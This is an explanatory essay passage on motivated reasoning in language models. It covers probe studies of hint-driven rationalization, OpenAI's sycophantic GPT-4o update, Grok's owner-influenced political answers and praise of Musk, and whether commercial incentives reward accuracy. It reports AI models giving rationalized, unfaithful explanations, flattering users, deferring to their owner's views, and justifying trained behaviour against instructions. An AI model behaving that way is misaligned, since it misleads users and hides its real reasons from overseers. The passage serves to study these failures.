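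A model's knowledge of its past choices seems to depend on what it can see of the earlier conversation. Wu told 15 models, without pressuring them, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine of them almost never accepted this. But when DeepSeek-R1's first reply gave its choice without reasons, the share of false claims it accepted rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models caught nearly every false claim, with or without reasons in their first reply.

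### Predicting rationalization from inside the network

A model's explanation is only more output, whether it comes before or after the answer. To look for causes elsewhere, researchers can examine the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. One tool for this is a probe, a small separate program that learns to predict something from those numbers.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes on three small models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B). They asked each question with and without a hint and sorted the answers into three groups. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they called its reasoning "motivated". If it kept an answer other than the hinted one, they counted it as resisting the hint. If it would have given the hinted answer anyway, they counted its answer and the hint as aligned. They mostly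 excluded cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint.

The researchers recorded the model's activations after it had read the question but before it wrote any reasoning, and trained probes to predict which answers would be motivated. On new questions, the probes achieved an AUC between 65% and 82%. AUC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen motivated case than to a randomly chosen case of another kind, so guessing gives 50% and perfect prediction gives 100%.

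These early probes distinguished motivated answers from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read all of the reasoning. Probes that used activations from the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano. The network's activations therefore contained information about the hint's influence that was missing from the written reasoning.

The probe may be detecting that the model is unsure of the answer and therefore likely to follow a hint, so the early result doesn't show that the model had already decided. In the same way, a teacher who knows which pupils haven't studied can predict who will copy from a neighbour before any of them has thought of copying. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they don't yet know which features the probes rely on, or whether those features cause the behaviour. Researchers could find out by changing the activations and checking whether the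 answer changes.

The most effective type of hint also invited rationalization, because it presented the hinted answer as the model's own earlier reply, followed by a request to explain the reasoning behind it. A person asked to explain an answer attributed to her would probably defend it too.

Other probes have found signs of true answers that models don't state. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues searched models' activations for a pattern that gave a statement and its negation opposite values, without labelling either as true. They could still use the pattern to identify true answers accurately when prompts pushed the models to give wrong ones. Hadas Orgad and colleagues later reported that the correct answer can be identified from a model's activations even when the model repeatedly gives a wrong one.

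Such evidence might improve on the Bullshit Index, which treats another of the model's answers as its belief. But information inside a network isn't necessarily a belief either. Mirtaheri and Belkin could often tell from the final activations which answer the hint had suggested, even when the model had rejected that answer. A probe for truth may likewise find information that the model doesn't use.

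### What "motivated" means here

Kunda's motivated reasoner wants a particular conclusion. Nothing in the hint experiments suggests that a model wants the answer to be C, and if the hint had pointed to B, the model might have defended B just as well. Mirtaheri and Belkin call the reasoning motivated because the model "rationalizes a pre-determined answer", as a student does when copying a result from the back of the book and inventing steps that lead to it.

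A student who takes an answer from the back of the book may still care about being right, because those answers are usually correct. A professor's opinion is also evidence, so a model that follows it is not necessarily ignoring the truth. The model goes wrong when it presents the answer as the result of independent reasoning, because the professor's opinion then looks like two separate opinions.

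The conclusion a model justifies can come from its training rather than from a hint. Howe and Carroll (2025) found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that reinforcement training can lead a model to justify trained behaviour that goes against its instructions.

A user who suspects that her opinion influenced a model's answer can learn more by asking again several times without stating her opinion than by asking the model to explain its answer.

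## What deployed systems have done and whose interests they served

Even if an AI model has nothing to gain or lose, the company that made it does. A user can keep her own opinion out of a question to a chatbot, but she can't remove the choices the company made when it trained the model and wrote its hidden instructions. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok have both shown in public how a company's interests can affect a chatbot's answers.

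### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that this version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

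The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a training reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a correction scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward depends on how much the thumbs count:

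| Weight on the thumbs | Reward for the correction | Reward for the flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Training switches from favouring the correction to favouring the flattery between 40% and 50%, and it can turn such a slight edge into a strong habit. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also come from users, who may be marking down corrections of their own mistakes.

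OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, but it did not measure sycophancy in any of those that could decide a launch. Its safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of real users the new version and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later said this was "the wrong call".

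The A/B test suggested that users liked the new version, which may well have been true, since Cheng and colleagues later found that people rate flattering answers more highly. The mistake was probably in treating liking as a sign of quality, rather than in the test itself. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help when users come to regret bad advice, but a person can also be satisfied for years with an adviser who never tells her she is wrong.

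Neither account suggests that OpenAI wanted a sycophantic model, and its published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. But it did want a product that people liked. When the user data conflicted with the testers' doubts, it went with the data, which suited it. That looks like motivated reasoning by people at OpenAI, although a company that simply trusted numbers over impressions would have done the same.

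The evidence comes from OpenAI's explanation of its own mistake. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and writes only that each change "may have played a part". It would have to train versions of the model with one change removed at a time to find out which changes mattered.

### Grok's politics

Grok answers questions on X, the social network that Musk also controls. When a user asked it to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", so his intention to change the answer is on record. The new answer was low fertility rates, which matches his own view, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

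To look for a wider pattern, New York Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, under system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July 2025, xAI's changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times as quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

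If the reporters used the same underlying model throughout and changed only the prompt, the prompt must have caused the shift. Some answers moved left, which suggests that xAI couldn't steer Grok as it liked on every subject. But the test can't show whether Grok became more or less accurate, because questions about ideology have no set of correct answers to check against, and a shift to the right could correct an earlier slant or add a new one.

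One of the changes was an instruction for Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok afterwards told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group. The instruction gave Grok a prior belief about sources without specifying a conclusion, and a reasoner who distrusts a newspaper will rationally learn less from what it prints. A company can therefore bias answers on many topics with a single instruction that mentions none of them.

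### Asking what the owner thinks

Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025, sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering questions on contested topics. In *Grok* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison reports asking it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok wrote in its visible reasoning that it had no personal opinions, then searched for Musk's stance, including his posts on X, and answered "Israel". In another person's test, 54 of the 64 citations in an answer about the conflict referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The news site TechCrunch found it doing the same on other contested topics.

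Grok did not do this every time. In a run another user reported, it looked for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom "you" support, it produced a table of arguments for both sides despite the one-word limit.

xAI doesn't seem to have told Grok to follow Musk. Willison got Grok to print its system prompt, which didn't mention Musk and included an instruction to find sources representing all parties. He guessed that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so used Musk's opinions as a guide to its own.

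A few days later, xAI gave much the same explanation. It said that when asked what it thought, Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinion, then looked up what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". xAI added a line to the prompt requiring "independent analysis" instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another new instruction, which Willison (2025) also reproduced, told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity or preferences.

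The searches are well documented because they leave a record, whereas a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. It is less certain that the searches changed the answers, since Grok might have said "Israel" anyway. Someone could check by asking Grok the question many times, both with Musk's posts available and with them blocked.

This explanation of the cause is inferred, but it fits the difference between "you" and "one", because only "you" makes the question about Grok's own opinion. It also fits the experiments in which models favoured whichever company a prompt said had made them. But xAI had an interest in an innocent explanation, and outsiders couldn't inspect the training, which might have taught Grok to defer to Musk even though the prompt didn't.

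If xAI is right, Grok acted like a new employee who checks what the boss has said before giving a reporter his opinion. Grok was similarly cautious even though it had no job to lose and apparently no one had told it to be.

### Praise for Musk

In November 2025, Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* lists its claims that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, smarter than Einstein and "the single greatest person in modern history". Many of the posts soon disappeared.

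Musk said that people had manipulated Grok with adversarial prompts, which are designed to make a system say things its makers didn't intend. This would explain some of the answers. If a user tells a chatbot to argue that Musk is the greatest athlete alive, its answer mainly shows that it follows instructions. But The Daily Beast's *Musk Makes His Hitler-Loving Chatbot Praise Him as a Handsome Genius* reports that many of the prompts were open-ended and that Grok seemed to praise Musk without being asked.

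Grok's praise of Musk is documented, but no one outside xAI has established what caused it. Someone at the company may have asked for it. Grok may also have learned it from admiring posts about Musk, or its earlier tendency to identify with him may have persisted.

Around the same time, xAI published its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), which reports how often its models gave in to a user's mistaken suggestion, such as the claim that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen. The rate was 7% for Grok 4, 19% for Grok 4.1 when it reasoned before answering, and 23% when it answered directly. xAI also states in the card that training against sycophancy had reduced it. Both can be true if Grok 4.1 would have been even worse without that training, but users still got a more sycophantic model than before.

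This test can't explain the praise, because a model that doesn't agree with users' mistakes about chemistry might still flatter its owner. In xAI's 2026 *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, the model similarly avoided one failing for the most part but showed another. On an internal test, misleading suggestions from the user lowered its accuracy by only 0.01%. On another test, it slanted a factual answer toward one side of a contested issue, or gave an opinion where it should have stayed neutral, in 20.4% of cases. These tests differ from the earlier ones, so they can't show whether Grok has improved since version 4.1. They also don't show whether the slant favours Musk's views. A tester could check by asking the same questions about Musk and about the heads of rival companies.

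### What developers say they want

xAI says that its system prompts steer Grok toward "maximal truth-seeking". Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, goes into more detail. It says that Anthropic wants Claude to care about the truth, to avoid motivated reasoning, and to examine convenient conclusions at least as strictly as inconvenient ones. OpenAI's rules, called the Model Spec, say more about conduct. They tell the assistant not to flatter users or steer them toward an agenda of its own, and not to let the facts in an answer change with the way a user phrases the question.

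The difference resembles the dispute between Zagzebski and Goldman. Anthropic asks for a motive as well as good conduct, while OpenAI concentrates on conduct, the part an outsider can check.

Under Anthropic's constitution, the company's interests should get no special weight when Claude informs or advises people, and Claude should help with a critical news story about Anthropic as readily as with one about anyone else. This would be fairly easy to test by giving Claude the same request twice, once naming Anthropic and once naming a rival.

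Esben Kran and colleagues' *DarkBench* (2025), a set of tests for manipulative behaviour, asked models from five companies for comparisons of this kind. Some of the models favoured their makers' products. Kran and colleagues concluded that companies had explicitly designed them to do so, but the answers alone can't establish that, since the models Lehr and colleagues tested favoured even an invented maker.

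Stated aims are weak evidence of what a system does. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released a flattering version of GPT-4o, and Grok's prompt called for sources from all sides while Grok was looking up Musk's views. But written aims give outsiders a standard to hold a company to. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised that problems such as deception could block a launch even when user tests looked good. Outsiders would need to see the company's test results to judge whether it keeps that promise.

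### Whether accuracy pays

Dan Williams, a different philosopher from Bernard Williams, is more optimistic about companies' interests. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the idea that chatbots are "technocratising" to his March 2026 essay "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion". Social media, he argues, took power from experts and gave it to the public. Language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion", in a line that Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes with approval. Put together with his view that companies profit from accuracy, the argument runs roughly like this:

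1. People pay for AI systems that give them correct answers, so companies profit by making their models accurate.
2. On most factual questions, expert opinion is the best available guide.
3. So companies will build models whose answers stay close to expert opinion.
4. As more people consult such models, public opinion will move toward the experts.

Premise 1, about profit, is strongest where customers can spot mistakes. A programmer learns within minutes whether the code runs, and will switch products if it keeps failing. But a man who asks whether he was unfair to his sister may never learn that the answer was wrong, and may like the product more because of that answer. GPT-4o supports both sides of the argument, because users' approval helped get a worse model released, but OpenAI withdrew it within days once the behaviour became obvious.

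AI companies can also make money from people other than their users. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT, and other companies had already put them in their AI products. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) warns that AI companies may come to profit from manipulating users on behalf of advertisers and investors. This is a forecast, and a labelled advertisement beside an answer needn't change the answer. But advertisers have a stake in which products the model recommends, and a company that sells advertising has a reason to accommodate them.

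The premise also depends on owners wanting profit above all. A rich owner may be willing to lose some customers to spread his opinions, as press barons have done with newspapers.

Premise 2, about experts, is sound as a general policy, but experts are sometimes wrong. Erdős, for example, was wrong about a conjecture that GPT-6 Astra disproved.

It is harder to establish whether chatbots change people's opinions (step 4). A Language Log post mentions an article that uses a large American election survey to argue that social media is populist while AI favours elites. Such a survey can show that chatbot users differ from social media users, but not that chatbots caused the difference, because people who already trust experts may be more inclined to use them. The same post points to reports of "AI psychosis", in which long conversations with a chatbot seem to feed a person's delusions. An overall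 shift towards expert opinion can therefore hide a few users who have moved far from it.

In *Pro-social media*, Matthews distinguishes technologies that bring people's views of reality together from those that drive them apart. His best example of the first kind is American television news from the 1950s to the 1990s, when most people watched one of three networks. A few widely used chatbots might also bring views together. But people can converge on a mistake as easily as on the truth, and if millions rely on one system, its owner can quickly change what it tells all of them.

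An essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi for the Knight First Amendment Institute compares language models with markets and bureaucracies. Farrell and Shalizi argue that none of these has intentions, yet each rearranges power among people. A tax office with no intention of favouring landowners will still do so reliably if landowners write the forms. They also point out that a statistical model trained for good average performance does worse in rare situations. A company can therefore earn a reputation for accuracy by answering common questions well while serving small groups badly.

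### How accurate the products are

If accuracy is profitable, products on the market should be accurate, and a few studies have tested whether they are. Early in 2025, the Columbia Journalism Review tested Grok-2 and Grok-3 with quotations from 200 articles by 20 news publishers, repeating a design it had used on ChatGPT. That March, its partners at Columbia's Tow Center published results for eight chatbots with web search, which had to identify the article each quotation came from. More than 60% of the answers were wrong. Although users could have checked these answers with an ordinary search, commercial pressure had not yet made the chatbots accurate. But tracing a quotation to its source is a narrower task than telling true from false, and the products have changed a great deal since then.

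During 2025, many people on X asked Grok or a rival, Perplexity, whether a post was accurate. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand compared a sample of the bots' verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. The bots agreed with the professionals a little more than half the time, somewhat less often than the professionals agreed with one another. So the bots did worse than the professionals, but by less than the raw figure suggests, because some posts are hard for anyone to judge.

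Agreement with professional fact-checkers is also an imperfect measure of truth. If a bot and a fact-checker rely on the same newspaper report, they will share its errors. A bot could also agree with fact-checkers on most topics but depart from them on the few its owner cares about, so anyone testing for owner influence has to check those topics separately.

### What observation can and cannot isolate

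Deployed products show which failures found in experiments happen in practice, and sometimes reveal failures that no one had thought to test for. Laboratory studies had measured sycophancy well before April 2025, but none could have predicted how one company's combination of small changes would affect the daily conversations of hundreds of millions of people. Experiments also rarely test what happens when a system's owner has strong opinions and access to the system prompt.

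They are much worse at showing how common a failure is. People share outrageous answers and ignore dull ones, so a hundred screenshots of Grok praising Musk might come from a thousand conversations or from ten million. Companies also change the product as soon as a failure becomes embarrassing, which is good for users but leaves investigators unable to reproduce the failure.

The Times partly solved this problem by rerunning old prompts instead of relying on old screenshots. This worked because past versions of Grok's prompts were available. But training influences a model more deeply than prompts do, and outsiders can't rerun a commercial model's training.

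Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask another company's model the same question. Comparing the answers may reveal a slant that only one owner wanted, but it is less likely to reveal a mistake that both models learned from the same text.
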